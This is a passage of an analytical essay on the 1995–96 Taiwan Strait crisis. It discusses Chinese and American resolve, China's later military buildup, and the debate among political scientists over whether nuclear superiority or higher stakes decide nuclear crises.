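The White House did less well with Congress. Ross found that, after seeing what followed the Cornell visa, members became more reluctant to force the president into actions that might provoke China. But they also became more eager to attack his China policy for political advantage, which made it harder for him to cooperate with Beijing.

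### Did Chinese force change American policy?

Ross rejects the view that China's use of force coerced the Clinton administration into reversing the improvement in relations with Taiwan and opposing its independence, and that the United States should therefore take a harder line. He cites two works from 1997 as examples of this view, John Garver's book *Face Off* and Arthur Waldron's article "How Not to Deal with China." Waldron's article came out in March 1997, before Jiang's state visit and more than a year before Clinton stated the three no's in Shanghai. The argument that China had coerced Washington therefore predates Clinton's remarks, though they made it look stronger.

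Ross presents his article as a challenge to this view, but he agrees with much of it. He too thinks that Chinese force stopped the trend in American policy and put Taiwan back on the agenda. He disagrees about what the United States lost. In his account, China wanted policy changes and the United States wanted to keep its reputation, so both could succeed. He also draws a different lesson, that Washington should avoid mistakes like the visa.

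Whether the Americans lost anything depends partly on the starting point used for comparison. Washington made concessions relative to its position in the summer of 1995, when Lee had just spoken at Cornell, but Ross says this returned it to its position in 1994. The Lake and Tyson memo supports Ross's view, because it shows that the president's senior advisers wanted to move back toward the one-China policy anyway. They proposed a major speech defending the policy and wanted American officials to say openly that they opposed UN membership for Taiwan. On this evidence, China was pushing the administration in a direction it already wanted to go, and Congress was the main obstacle.

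The American concessions are weak evidence for the power of Chinese resolve if Clinton's advisers did not much value the policy they gave up.

But Lake and Tyson wrote less than a week after China's first missile tests, and they described their proposals as a response to China's "strong reaction" to Lee's visit. That anger may have helped convince them that they needed to return to the old policy. The July tests were probably not the main reason, since in his letter to Jiang, Clinton complained about canceled visits and the recalled ambassador but did not mention missiles.

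The best evidence that the second round of missiles mattered is that the Americans would not negotiate over Taiwan at the October 1995 summit but did at the October 1997 summit. According to Ross, many in the administration had concluded after March 1996 that the relationship needed repair. In July 1996 Lake went to Beijing and proposed an exchange of state visits.

But other things had also changed. Clinton and Jiang agreed to the visits in November 1996, just after Clinton had won reelection and no longer had to fear what voters would think of a banquet for Jiang. China also offered more in return, including progress on arms proliferation and human rights. Sutter writes only that the crisis was widely seen as having "added incentive" to existing efforts to reassure Beijing.

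China's show of force probably made the United States give its assurances sooner and in public, but probably changed their content little. Ross thinks both countries could have gotten what they wanted without a confrontation, since both were content to return to the position before Lee's visit. That is easier to see in hindsight than it was in the fall of 1995, when Chinese leaders had tried diplomacy, had gotten no public assurances, and believed that milder measures would not have held Washington's attention.

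Ross treats the two sides' goals as separate, but they may not have been. An Asian government that saw the Americans send carriers in 1996 and then give Beijing public assurances in 1998 might have concluded that threats work on Washington. Bosco thinks Beijing itself concluded roughly this, and that it kept building up its forces because it saw American strength without a clear will to use it. Ross's interviews suggest instead that China built up its forces because it now expected the Americans to fight.

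### What it cost

The Pentagon began to treat a conflict over Taiwan as the most likely way for the United States to end up in a major war. It made planning for war with China a priority, which affected budgets and the choice of weapons. Interest also grew in missile defense for the region, possibly in cooperation with Taiwan.

American officers had also been alarmed during the crisis by how little contact they had with Taiwan's military, and they set about improving it. Beijing had used force partly to isolate Taiwan, but the American and Taiwanese militaries ended up working more closely than before.

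Chinese leaders knew about these drawbacks and thought the gains outweighed them. In June 1996 Premier Li Peng said that Americans had "come to realize the importance of China." China's standing in Southeast Asia suffered only briefly. Some governments there blamed Taiwan for the trouble, and China won praise for its currency policy in the financial crisis that began in 1997.

Sending the carriers also hurt the United States. Many Chinese felt humiliated because the carriers reminded them of foreign powers' nineteenth-century gunboats. Some Chinese policymakers were especially angry because they had already told Washington that no attack was coming. Ross describes a consensus among educated and urban Chinese that the United States was a "semi-enemy." He also thinks the carriers made Taiwan more confident that the United States would defend it no matter who started the conflict, which made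 it harder for Washington to restrain Taiwan. Lee's 1999 statement is at least consistent with this.

### Why China bought destroyers and missiles

In 1996, after the confrontation, China began negotiating to buy Russian Sovremenny-class destroyers, which carry Sunburn anti-ship missiles. Ross says one important purpose of the ships was to make the United States more hesitant to intervene again. China also deployed more M-9 missiles in Fujian and worked on cruise missiles. Ross's interviewees told him that missiles might be the only conventional weapons China could rely on to deter Taiwanese independence, because the Americans had no way to defeat them. The Global Taiwan Institute says the crisis started a long run of increases in China's defense budget, most of them above 10 percent a year.

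The crisis was not the only cause of China's military buildup. White House staff wrote in July 1995 that China was already deploying more missiles opposite Taiwan. Ross allows that China might have bought much the same weapons anyway, but he thinks the expectation of fighting the United States affected how many it bought, how good they were and how quickly they arrived.

China's leaders would have had less reason to spend this money if they had believed that their greater determination was enough in 1996. They had found that caring deeply about Taiwan did not keep the American navy away, and they set out to make its return more dangerous. In the critical-risk formula, they were trying to use conventional weapons to raise C, the harm that war would do to the United States. Sinking a carrier would kill thousands of Americans, and China could threaten to do it without breaking its promise on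 nuclear weapons.

But they still counted on resolve. Bosco quotes a press report that Chinese generals wanted to be able to sink two carrier fleets, the number Washington had sent, because they believed the Americans would then not dare to intervene. He also quotes Rear Admiral Luo Yuan, who imagined sinking one or two carriers with up to 10,000 deaths and said, "We'll see how frightened America is." Luo assumed that Americans would not accept such losses for Taiwan. His argument still depends on China caring more about Taiwan, but it also requires weapons that could inflict those losses, and the Chinese military had very few of them in 1996.

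China has many more military options now. In 2000 Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution could argue convincingly that China could not invade Taiwan, even under very favorable assumptions. By 2021 the Global Taiwan Institute judged that a successful landing was within China's reach, and the American commander in the Pacific told the Senate that the threat could materialize within six years. Gunness and Saunders found in 2022 that China had developed many more options short of war, as well as forces designed to keep the United States out of one. Chinese pressure on Taiwan has continued to grow, according to Brookings (2026), and a study published by the Hoover Institution treats coercion short of war as a likelier danger than invasion. In 1996 an American carrier could sit 100 miles off Taiwan with little risk of attack. A carrier there today would be well within range of Chinese aircraft,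 ships and missiles, so a president who sent one would be taking a much larger risk than Clinton did.

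## Did China care more, and how could anyone tell?

It is an easy mistake to infer China's resolve from the outcome of the crisis and then use that resolve to explain the outcome. If we conclude that China cared more because it got public assurances from Clinton despite being weaker than the United States, we can't then say it got the assurances because it cared more. The same reasoning would fit any result. If Clinton had conceded nothing, one could say just as confidently that the Americans were more determined.

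### Measuring resolve before the outcome

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer thinks this mistake is common in his field. New York Journal of Books' *Resolve in International Politics (Princeton Studies in Political Behavior)*, a review of his 2016 book, quotes him as saying that scholars may infer resolve "tautologically from the outcomes" they want it to explain. The mistake is understandable. SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a summary of a talk he gave for a Pentagon research program, notes that nobody can observe resolve directly and that an opponent's breaking point is hard to work out.

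Kertzer's slides for that talk, *Resolve in international politics* (2019), describe how he tried to avoid the problem. In experiments on Americans' support for military interventions, he varied the situation and separately measured traits such as patience, attitude to risk, self-control and concern with honor in areas of life unrelated to politics. He then studied great powers' military interventions from 1946 to 2003, again measuring the situation and the traits independently of the outcome. He found that resolve came from a combination of stakes and traits, and that it still mattered when measured this way. So resolve can be a real cause, but nobody tested Jiang Zemin's or Bill Clinton's self-control.

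In a 1975 article on why big nations lose small wars, Andrew Mack argued that the gap in power itself predicts which side will care more, because the weak side is fighting for survival and the strong side is not. His argument avoids circularity, but it fits the Taiwan crisis badly because nobody was threatening to conquer China in 1996. It also implies that almost any weak state is more resolute than its opponent, including weak states that gave in.

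The best evidence for 1995–96 is therefore what each government had said, done and believed before anyone knew the result. Godwin and Miller (2013), in *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, show that since 1950 Beijing had prepared for the use of force with a graded series of warnings, from official protests through press commentary to statements by leaders. It gave such warnings before fighting in Korea, on the Indian and Soviet borders, and in Vietnam in 1979. It also gave them in 1991, when politicians in Taipei were debating whether to limit the Republic of China's claim to sovereignty. China thus treated Taiwan's status as serious four years before Lee Teng-hui went to Cornell.

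The same record also shows caution. Godwin and Miller found that China had consistently tried to avoid a military confrontation with the United States since the Korean War, even when it threatened force. Zhang (2023), in *Coercion in Cross-Strait Relations*, finds that China's coercion in 1995–96 was its largest since the Cold War in any dispute over territory, Taiwan or Tibet, and attributes this to Taiwan's importance as a "core interest." We can infer from this how Beijing ranked its own disputes, but not how much danger from the United States it would have accepted.

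### Taiwan and the survival of the regime

In 2001 Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at MIT, tried to explain why China might fight a war that it would probably lose. Christensen (2001), in *Posing Problems without Catching Up*, lists four beliefs that could lead Chinese leaders to attack in some combination:

- that holding back would cost the regime too much;
- that American casualties, or the prospect of them, would keep the United States out or make it withdraw;
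- that American forces were too busy elsewhere to respond effectively;
- that China could separate the United States from its Asian allies.

Only the fear for the regime is about how much China cared. The belief about casualties is about how little the Americans cared, and the other two are mostly about how much American power would reach the strait. These last beliefs could lead a Chinese government to attack even if it wasn't unusually determined.

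Christensen argues that the market reforms of 1978 left the Communist Party with little ideological justification for ruling, so it had to rely on economic growth and nationalism. Japan had taken Taiwan from China in 1895, and Christensen ranks that loss with the Nanjing massacre of 1937 as perhaps the greatest humiliation in Chinese history. People still reviled Li Hongzhang, the official they blamed for negotiating the island away. A leader who seemed to be letting Taiwan go a second time would give his rivals grounds to attack him and might be remembered as Li was.

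A government analyst told Christensen in June 2000 that the party was used to complaints about the economy, but that members of the public had never before routinely called its leaders traitors. He thought these accusations alone would probably drive the leadership to war if Taiwan kept refusing to discuss reunification, regardless of the economic damage or the likelihood of American intervention.

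This testimony is striking but weak evidence about 1995. The analyst traced the change in mood to events of 1999, including NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He was also talking to an American scholar, and a Chinese official who wants Washington to take a threat seriously has good reason to say that his leaders would have no choice. By January 2001, Christensen found people in Beijing more optimistic, because Taiwan's new president was in political trouble and time seemed to be on China's side. Taiwan was no less important to them than it had been six months earlier, but they no longer felt cornered.

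Better evidence comes from the crisis itself. Senior generals pressed Jiang for harsher action in June 1995, before China had fired a missile or anyone could know how the dispute would end. That October, after his New York summit with Clinton was announced, Jiang took his top commanders to watch air and naval exercises and boarded a command ship. Ross thinks this publicly tied Jiang to using force to resist Taiwan's independence. Since politicians don't usually take personal charge of an issue they expect to drop, his role suggests that he meant to persist.

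However, China's stake in the crisis depended partly on how close its leaders thought Taiwan was to formal independence. They had a great deal to lose if that happened, but they could live with the existing arrangement for a long time. Christensen met nobody in Beijing who wanted to run Taiwan's daily affairs. His sources wanted Taipei to return to some vague idea of "one China" and negotiate on that basis, but said Taiwan could keep its autonomy, its democracy and even its army.

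Christensen found these modest aims worrying. A government that wants only a small concession may be quicker to use force because it expects its opponents to decide that the concession isn't worth a long war.

### How many deaths would drive the Americans out?

Between 1995 and 2000 Christensen asked civilian and military experts in Beijing and Shanghai what the United States would endure for Taiwan. Several of them, and the colleagues they described, disagreed mainly about how quickly the Americans would give up and how much China would lose in the process. A minority thought China could deter the Americans from intervening at all. Others thought the Americans would leave after a few casualties, and still others thought it would take hundreds or perhaps as many as 10,000.

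Their favorite example was Somalia, where the United States ended its operations after 18 soldiers died in the Battle of Mogadishu in 1993. The Chinese military's newspaper wrote in April 1996, five weeks after Taiwan's election, that the American government "had no alternative but to succumb to mass pressure." In 1999 Zhang Zhaozhong, a professor at China's National Defense University, said that Americans could "never afford to take a beating, not even a light one."

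Kertzer uses Somalia as an example too, and contrasts it with France, which stayed in the First World War after Verdun. He argues that a country's endurance depends on its stakes as well as its character. France was fighting an army on its own soil, while the Americans in Somalia were on a humanitarian mission. Anyone who concludes from Somalia that the United States would also abandon Taiwan has to assume either that Americans would care as little about Taiwan as about Somalia or that they could never bear losses for anything. But about 36,000 Americans had died in Korea and 58,000 in Vietnam, and Godwin and Miller report that the Chinese did not think core American interests were at stake in either place.

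Even analysts who thought that China had the advantage in resolve wanted better weapons. Chu Shulong, who worked for a research institute attached to Chinese intelligence, wrote in 1999 that China could fairly effectively hold off armed intervention if its strategic forces and advanced conventional weapons reached a tenth of the enemy's. In 1996 China could not find the American carriers, so it could not test how many deaths the Americans would tolerate.

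Most of the statements Christensen quotes about casualties were made after the crisis, but some of the other beliefs are older. In 1993 Chinese officers told him the Gulf War had drawn many American supply and transport assets out of East Asia. An internal military study from the same year called the United States a "beggar policeman" because it depended so much on help from its allies. The events of March 1996 gave these beliefs a little support, because the *Nimitz* had to come from the Persian Gulf and never reached the waters off Taiwan, and most Asian governments said little in public.

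### What the Americans had at stake

China almost certainly cared more than the United States about Taiwan's legal status. Ross calls that status peripheral to American security. For most of 1995 Washington acted accordingly, letting China vent its anger and hoping Taiwan would learn from it.

The missiles of March 1996 raised a different question about whether China could use force to intimidate an American partner without any response. American officials therefore feared that doing nothing would embolden Beijing and make allies doubt American promises. The Pentagon said China must not conclude that "the U.S. had lost interest in that area of the world." Anthony Lake told Liu Huaqiu, the visiting Chinese diplomat, that the exercises threatened vital American interests in the western Pacific.

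China's effort to show how much it cared therefore gave the Americans more reason to care. In Powell's formula, the missiles increased what Washington would lose by submitting, and in the invented example that loss alone raised the American limit above China's.

Some scholars think governments worry too much about this kind of loss. They say leaders judge an opponent by its power and its interests in the dispute at hand, and pay little attention to whether it backed down elsewhere. *Intuitive deterrence theorists…with feelings?* (Chubb, Yoxon and colleagues, 2026) reviews this argument. More recent research has found that a state that backs down is more likely to face further challenges. Ross found that the carriers changed what Chinese leaders expected, so he sides with those who think reputation mattered in 1996. But even if American officials were wrong about reputation, it could still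 affect their resolve as long as they believed they had something to lose.

Ross found that the two carrier groups surprised many Chinese leaders, and he concludes that they had underrated American resolve. This is useful evidence because it compares what they expected with what the Americans did, which avoids the circularity of judging resolve by who won. They probably made the mistake because they compared how much each country cared about Taiwan, where China was far ahead, and overlooked what else the Americans thought they were defending. But their surprise doesn't show that the Americans would have fought, because what they had misjudged was whether Washington would send ships, which is much easier than fighting.

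People in general may make a similar error. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) asked ordinary Americans to judge which of two unnamed countries would stand firm in a crisis. The respondents relied heavily on capabilities, stakes, signals and past actions, as deterrence theory predicts, but they also rated democracies as less resolved than autocracies. Kertzer reports that 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament made very similar judgments. No experiment has tested whether Chinese leaders shared this bias against democracies, but if they did, they would have underestimated Clinton's resolve.

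The same bias could lead Americans to overrate China's resolve. Chubb and colleagues surveyed 13,051 people in 11 countries around China in 2022, asking how China would act in a crisis with their own country. People who disliked China thought it more resolved, and dislike predicted their answers about as well as their view of China's strength did. So the common American belief that China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does is probably right, but the fact that many Americans hold it is weak evidence that it's true.

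China had more at stake than the United States in 1995, when the dispute was about Lee's visa. The gap had narrowed by March 1996 and may have closed, but we can't tell because we have no common measure for Taiwan's status and America's reputation.

### Which signals were costly?

A bluffing government can talk as tough as a determined one, so opponents learn more from a costly signal, an action that a less determined government would be unwilling to take. Some of these actions burden the government immediately, such as moving an army to the coast. Others hurt it only if it backs down later, such as making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

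Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is equally likely to be determined or bluffing, and that a determined government would hold a certain exercise 90 percent of the time. If a bluffing government would hold it 80 percent of the time, seeing the exercise raises the chance that Beijing is determined only to 53 percent (0.45/0.85). If the cost is high enough that a bluffing government would hold it only 20 percent of the time, the chance rises to 82 percent (0.45/0.55). The size of an exercise is therefore evidence of resolve only if it would have deterred a bluffing government.

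| Action | Cost or risk to the government taking it | Evidence of resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese officers' talk of sacrificing cities | Almost none | Weak |
| Jiang's appearance at the October exercises | Blame at home if he later gave way | Moderate |
| China's first March missiles | An accident, anger among Taiwan's voters, alarm in Asia | Moderate, but China privately promised not to attack |
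| China's last missile and landing exercise, after the carriers had their orders | A clash with a stronger navy | The best on the Chinese side, but the carriers kept their distance |
| American silence in November | None | None, though Beijing took it as a sign of indifference |
| The two carrier groups | Little military danger; worse relations with China; a damaged reputation if Washington later abandoned Taiwan | Moderate |

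China's missile launches are hard to interpret because they showed that Beijing would accept some danger and diplomatic harm, but also let it avoid a more dangerous attack. Chubb and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in August 2022, when China fired missiles around Taiwan and rehearsed a blockade after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. Many foreign observers saw this as proof that China would use force. Others noted that the editor of a state-run tabloid had talked of shooting down her plane, and concluded that Beijing didn't carry out its threats.

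Sending the carriers raises the opposite problem, because it may have been too safe to prove much. Ross writes that many Chinese were angry because the United States could threaten them without risk. In her book *Cheap Threats* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argues that this is a general American weakness. Precision weapons, drones, contractors and a volunteer army let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that threatening it reveals little about how much Washington cares. The targets of the threats she studied believed that the Americans might bomb for a while but doubted that they would see a war through.

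In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a commentary on the book, Sechser accepts that signals get their meaning from their costs but doubts her evidence. She found, across 19 cases, that American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War, when force was costlier, and 25 percent afterward. Sechser thinks three of the Cold War successes don't belong in the data, and without them the Cold War rate falls to 27 percent. One is a nuclear threat that the United States supposedly made to China in 1953 to end the Korean War. He finds no evidence that it ever reached Chinese officials, which weakens the claim an officer made to Chas Freeman that such threats had once worked.

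Sechser also asks why anyone would doubt America's willingness to use force if doing so really required so little sacrifice. He answers that long ground wars still demand great sacrifice from the United States, and that its efforts to avoid casualties make its reluctance plain. In his view, American signals reveal too much rather than too little.

This fits what Chinese analysts concluded after 1996 quite well. Ross's sources now assumed that the Americans would almost certainly intervene in a war over Taiwan. Most of Christensen's seem to have expected the same, yet several still believed that casualties would make the Americans leave. The carriers had convinced them that the United States would come, partly because Washington had now staked its reputation on Taiwan and would find it harder to stay away. But they could not learn from the carriers' voyage how many deaths the United States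 would accept, because no American on it was in much danger.

### Japan in 1941 and China in 1950

Even good evidence that a state cares more would not show that it will win. Christensen cites two governments that knowingly attacked a much stronger United States. One was Japan, whose capacity for war in 1937 was less than 10 percent of America's by one estimate and less than half by a much more generous one. Japanese leaders seem to have understood that a long war was hopeless. They attacked in 1941 out of wishful thinking about American resolve and a largely self-imposed belief that waiting would be worse.

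Debs (2024) uses a formal model in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* to show how both sides can be hopeful about such an unequal war. The strong state hopes its enemy is too weak to survive the first battle. The weak state can accept that it has fewer forces and still hope that the strong state lacks the will to go on. Japan's leaders could therefore judge the balance of power correctly and still misjudge how the war would go.

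Few governments have shown more willingness to suffer than Japan did over the next four years, but it lost completely. The attack on Pearl Harbor, which was meant to exploit weak American resolve, instead ended most Americans' doubts about fighting. China's actions in March 1996 backfired in the same way, on a far smaller scale.

China did better in Korea, though Christensen assumes it was even weaker relative to the United States in late 1950 than Japan had been. Its leaders had convinced themselves that war was inevitable and that a bold attack might drive the Americans off the peninsula. Their resolve was real, but it deterred no one because Washington didn't heed their warnings. Chinese troops pushed the Americans out of North Korea but could not expel them from the South, and the 1953 armistice left the border close to where it had been before the war.

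Before the Korean War began in 1950, Mao's government had been preparing to invade Taiwan. It postponed the invasion after Truman sent the Seventh Fleet, and never carried it out. Mao surely cared about Taiwan, which his enemies in the civil war still held, and he faced the United States in both Korea and Taiwan. But his army could walk into Korea across the Yalu River, while it needed a navy to reach Taiwan.

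## Does the side with more at stake usually win nuclear crises?

Neither Japan in 1941 nor China in 1950 had nuclear weapons, so their wars are a poor guide to what happens when both sides do. Confrontations between nuclear-armed states are closer to the 1995–96 crisis. Scholars have been comparing these confrontations for about forty years and still disagree about what decides their outcomes, partly because there have been so few.

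### Power or interests?

In his 1987 book *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance*, the political scientist Richard Betts set out two explanations for which state has the advantage in a nuclear crisis. The first is the balance of power, which favors the state that would come off better in a nuclear war. Under the second, the balance of interests, the state with more at stake has the advantage because its opponent will expect it to take more risks. Betts compared these explanations with Cold War crises over Berlin, Korea, Taiwan, Suez, Cuba and the Middle East, in which American or Soviet leaders made or hinted at nuclear threats.

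Neither idea fit well. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but Betts found that the decade was not a golden age of safety for Americans. American threats also continued after the advantage ended. Richard Nixon put nuclear forces on alert during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when the two arsenals were roughly equal.

The balance of interests was hard for an outsider to judge because both governments could usually claim a vital interest. In the Berlin crises of 1958–61, Moscow wanted to stop East Germany from losing its population through the open border, while Washington was protecting West Berlin and its promises to NATO.

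Betts also doubted that presidents had thought their threats through. In his account, they weren't consciously bluffing, but they weren't prepared to face the consequences if a threat failed. This is a problem for both ideas, which assume that leaders have some notion of how much risk they would accept.

### Kroenig's count of crises

Betts examined his cases one at a time, while Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, looked for a pattern across crises. He used the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, an academic database, to select the crises between 1946 and 2001 in which both sides had nuclear weapons. This gave him 20 crises and 26 pairs of opponents. He counted each pair twice, once from each side, for 52 observations.

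Kroenig counted an outright win as success and compromise, stalemate or defeat as failure. He measured stakes mainly by geography, assuming that the state closer to the disputed place had more to lose. He also allowed for conventional strength and for whether each state had a second-strike force.

States with the larger nuclear arsenal won crises about 54 percent of the time, and states with the smaller one about 15 percent. The advantage remained after Kroenig adjusted for other factors, but 52 observations are too few to tell how large it was. When three Harvard researchers reanalyzed his data, the plausible range for some effects ran from almost nothing to an 80 percent increase in the probability of winning.

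In Kroenig's theory, superiority wins crises by making the stronger state more resolute, because it lowers C in the critical-risk formula. He therefore does not think these victories show capability beating resolve. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser, a specialist in nuclear strategy, objected that Kroenig had not overcome the older argument, familiar from Jervis, that superiority matters little.

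Even if Kroenig is right, his results don't show whether the side with more at stake usually wins. He included stakes to isolate the effect of weapons, and he measured stakes by distance, which is crude. By that measure, Taiwan matters more to China than to the United States, which is reasonable, but the measure leaves out the reputation that Ross thinks Washington was defending. It also barely distinguishes India's stakes from Pakistan's in a border dispute, since both countries are close to it.

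### Sechser and Fuhrmann's count of threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2013), published in the same issue of *International Organization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Among the compellent threats it counted from 1918 to 2001, nuclear-armed states succeeded with 10 of their 50, or 20 percent, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded a little under a third of the time. Against a target that also had nuclear weapons, a larger arsenal gave no advantage.

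Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that this is because nuclear blackmail has little credibility. A nuclear state making demands seldom has a major interest at stake, usually has enough conventional force to get what it wants, and would face an enormous international backlash if it used the bomb. Its opponent therefore has good reason to doubt that it would.

The two studies' results differ partly because Kroenig's winners include states that only wanted to stop something from happening, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only attempts to make an opponent change course. Compelling an opponent is usually harder than deterring one, so a large arsenal could help a state keep what it has without helping it take more.

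Neither study specifically tested nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, reviewed both sets of cases and found an actual nuclear threat backing a demand in only 6 of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 50 cases and about 17 percent of Kroenig's. Kroenig's list includes the American airlift of Belgian troops into the Congo in 1964 and a 1984 scare over Soviet fighter jets reportedly on their way to Nicaragua. It is very unlikely that anyone in those episodes was comparing warheads. A Stimson Center review of Kroenig's 2018 book made the same criticism, arguing that conclusions about the nuclear balance "rest or fall on just a few key cases" and that the Congo and Angola are not among them.

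Kroenig could reply that nuclear weapons influence a crisis even if nobody mentions them. Kennedy did not have to remind Khrushchev that the United States had bombers. But that reply makes the theory very hard to test, because any crisis between two nuclear states then counts as evidence about nuclear weapons, whatever the crisis was about.

Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald suggest in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that nuclear crises work in different ways, and that only some carry a real danger of events running out of control. If so, an average over all of them depends on which kinds a researcher included, which could help explain why studies have found large effects, small ones and none.

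### How much depends on a few judgments?

*Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, 2013), a Harvard reanalysis of Kroenig's data, shows that small changes can alter his result. It first re-examines the statistics while keeping his historical judgments. Kroenig's 52 observations form 26 pairs, and if one state in a pair won outright, the other almost certainly didn't, so treating the observations as independent leads to overconfidence. Kroenig tried to correct for this, but an error in his data grouped the observations into 17 clusters instead of 26.

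Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5 percent of the time. For Kroenig's main result, that probability was originally 0.3 percent. Fixing the clusters raised it to 3.9 percent, and a method better suited to small samples raised it to 7.2 percent, just above the usual limit.

Higgins and colleagues then disputed some of Kroenig's facts. They removed France because it had no usable nuclear weapons in 1961, and Israel because, by the CIA's account, it had none in June 1967. They also challenged his changes to two outcomes in the ICB data. Kroenig changed the 1969 Sino-Soviet border conflict from a stalemate to a Soviet victory based on Henry Kissinger's memoirs, although Chinese troops stayed on the disputed island. He also changed Korea in 1950 from a Soviet victory to a stalemate. These two important changes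 are hard to reconcile with his defense elsewhere of the ICB data as having "stood the test of time."

To see how much these disputes mattered, Higgins and colleagues generated hundreds of versions of the dataset, replacing Kroenig's entries with their own at a chosen rate. When they gave each of their corrections only a 5 percent chance of being right, the result was no longer significant even by a looser 10 percent standard. But its p-value had started at 7.2 percent, so a small change was enough to push it past 10. Their test of the two outcomes that Kroenig had altered is more informative. Someone who thought ICB and Kroenig equally likely to be right about Korea and the border conflict could no longer be confident that superiority had any effect.

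A deeper problem is that the state with more nuclear weapons also had the stronger conventional forces in all but two of the pairs, the American-Soviet disputes over Angola and Afghanistan. No correction can separate the effects of these two advantages in such data.

Higgins and colleagues did find that states with a secure second-strike force won more often, and the result held up under most of the changes they made to their analysis. They warn against relying on this result because the sample is so small. If the result is right, China was less likely to win in 1996, because it had no dependable second-strike force.

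### What if 1995–96 was a draw?

ICB and Kroenig both record the Taiwan crisis as an American victory. Higgins and colleagues recommend changing it to a draw. They see no evidence that the carriers deterred an attack, and they credit China with deterring Taiwan from declaring independence.

Their first point is sound, because American officials did not expect an attack. Their second point has the same weakness as the claim they reject, because nobody has shown that Lee Teng-hui, who wanted higher status for Taiwan, was about to declare independence. China may therefore have deterred as little as the United States did.

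Higgins and colleagues do not report how Kroenig's result would change if only the Taiwan outcome were different. Each side of the comparison has 26 observations, so changing one outcome would move a simple win rate by about four percentage points.

| Verdict on 1995–96 | Larger arsenal wins | Smaller arsenal wins | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American victory (Kroenig) | 54% | 15% | 38 points |
| Draw (Higgins and colleagues) | 50% | 15% | 35 points |
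| Both sides succeeded (Ross) | 54% | 19% | 35 points |
| Chinese victory | 50% | 19% | 31 points |

Even if the crisis is counted as a Chinese victory, the side with the larger arsenal remains well ahead in the overall tally. This is one case among many, so changing the verdict on it is no reason to change one's view of nuclear superiority in general. But several disputed verdicts, including this one, can together determine whether the result is statistically significant.

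Downes and Glaser leave the crisis out of their list of nuclear compellent threats and class it as an attempt by China to deter the United States. That fits Chas Freeman's later account of the remark about Los Angeles. Ross, who focused on the missiles rather than the remark, called China's conduct coercive diplomacy. Both labels are defensible, and a researcher who had to pick one for a database would leave out part of what happened.

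### The disputes that never became crises

In Kroenig's main test, a state with one extra warhead counts as superior. Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, used the same data source, extended to 2010, but examined how large the advantage was. They tried every possible threshold for counting a crisis as unequal, from one arsenal being slightly larger than the other to twice as large and upward. They repeated the analysis with six different treatments of the disputed cases.

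States with slightly more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win crises, but this advantage disappeared once one side had at least twice as many. *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), Sukin's shorter account of the work, reports that the weaker state deterred its opponent in 82 percent of crises where one arsenal was at least 18 times larger. When the ratio was fifty or more, the stronger state always failed.

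This seems to support the idea that a weak state can win by caring more. Fanlo and Sukin's explanation is that a state facing a vastly larger arsenal will normally give way before a crisis begins, because it could be annihilated. It holds out only if giving way would also threaten its existence. The weak states that end up in crises are therefore unusually determined.

Suppose a strong state makes demands on weaker nuclear states in 100 disputes. In 90 of them, the weaker state has little at stake and quietly complies. In the other 10, it fears for its survival, refuses, and gets its way 8 times. A historian who studies only those 10 crises will find that the weaker side wins 80 percent of the time, although the stronger side got what it wanted in 92 of the 100 disputes.

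In this invented example, resolve does decide the crises, but capability decides most of the disputes. The record of crises would make determined weak states look far more successful than weak states in general. It would also be wrong to conclude that the strong state was hurt by its arsenal. Sukin warns that an American nuclear buildup "could actually backfire," but her own explanation doesn't support this, because a larger arsenal might be helping the United States win disputes that never reach the dataset.

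Some evidence counts against such hidden victories. Kyungwon Suh found in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) that states were no less likely to start a nuclear crisis against an opponent with a superior arsenal. Downes and Glaser also doubt that many governments make large concessions before anyone threatens them. Such concessions would be easy to see, and a government can usually wait to give way until it is threatened. Their argument is weaker for small concessions, which historians could miss.

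The Taiwan crisis fits Fanlo and Sukin's pattern poorly. By common estimates, the United States had about 11,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds in the mid-1990s and China had somewhat more than 200, a ratio of a little under fifty to one. None of the six treatments changes ICB's verdict of an American victory, so the crisis is an exception to the pattern. If the ratio had been slightly higher, it would also have been an exception to the rule that a fiftyfold advantage always fails. Calling the crisis a draw would help Fanlo and Sukin's argument about as much as it would hurt Kroenig's.

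Their explanation fits the Taiwan Strait crisis no better. China's leaders ended up confronting a much stronger navy largely because they misjudged how Washington would respond, not because giving way would have destroyed them.

Fanlo and Sukin also did not observe the weaker side's resolve. They offer it as an explanation for a pattern in the outcomes. The explanation is plausible, but anyone who cites their results as proof that the side that cares more wins crises is again inferring resolve from success.

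Warhead counts are also an imperfect measure of the nuclear balance. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (Logan 2022) uses archives and interviews to show that American and Soviet leaders judged the balance inconsistently and subjectively, and that it depended on much more than the number of weapons. The Pentagon had no nuclear war plan for China in 1996, so an advantage of fifty to one may have had little influence on officials who weren't thinking of using it.

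Debs (2026), in *On Nuclear Superiority and National Security*, studied the question with a mathematical model. He assumed, in favor of those who believe in superiority, that a better arsenal might let a state escape mutual destruction. Even then, greater nuclear capability clearly improved a state's security only under narrow conditions.

### Ten nuclear threats

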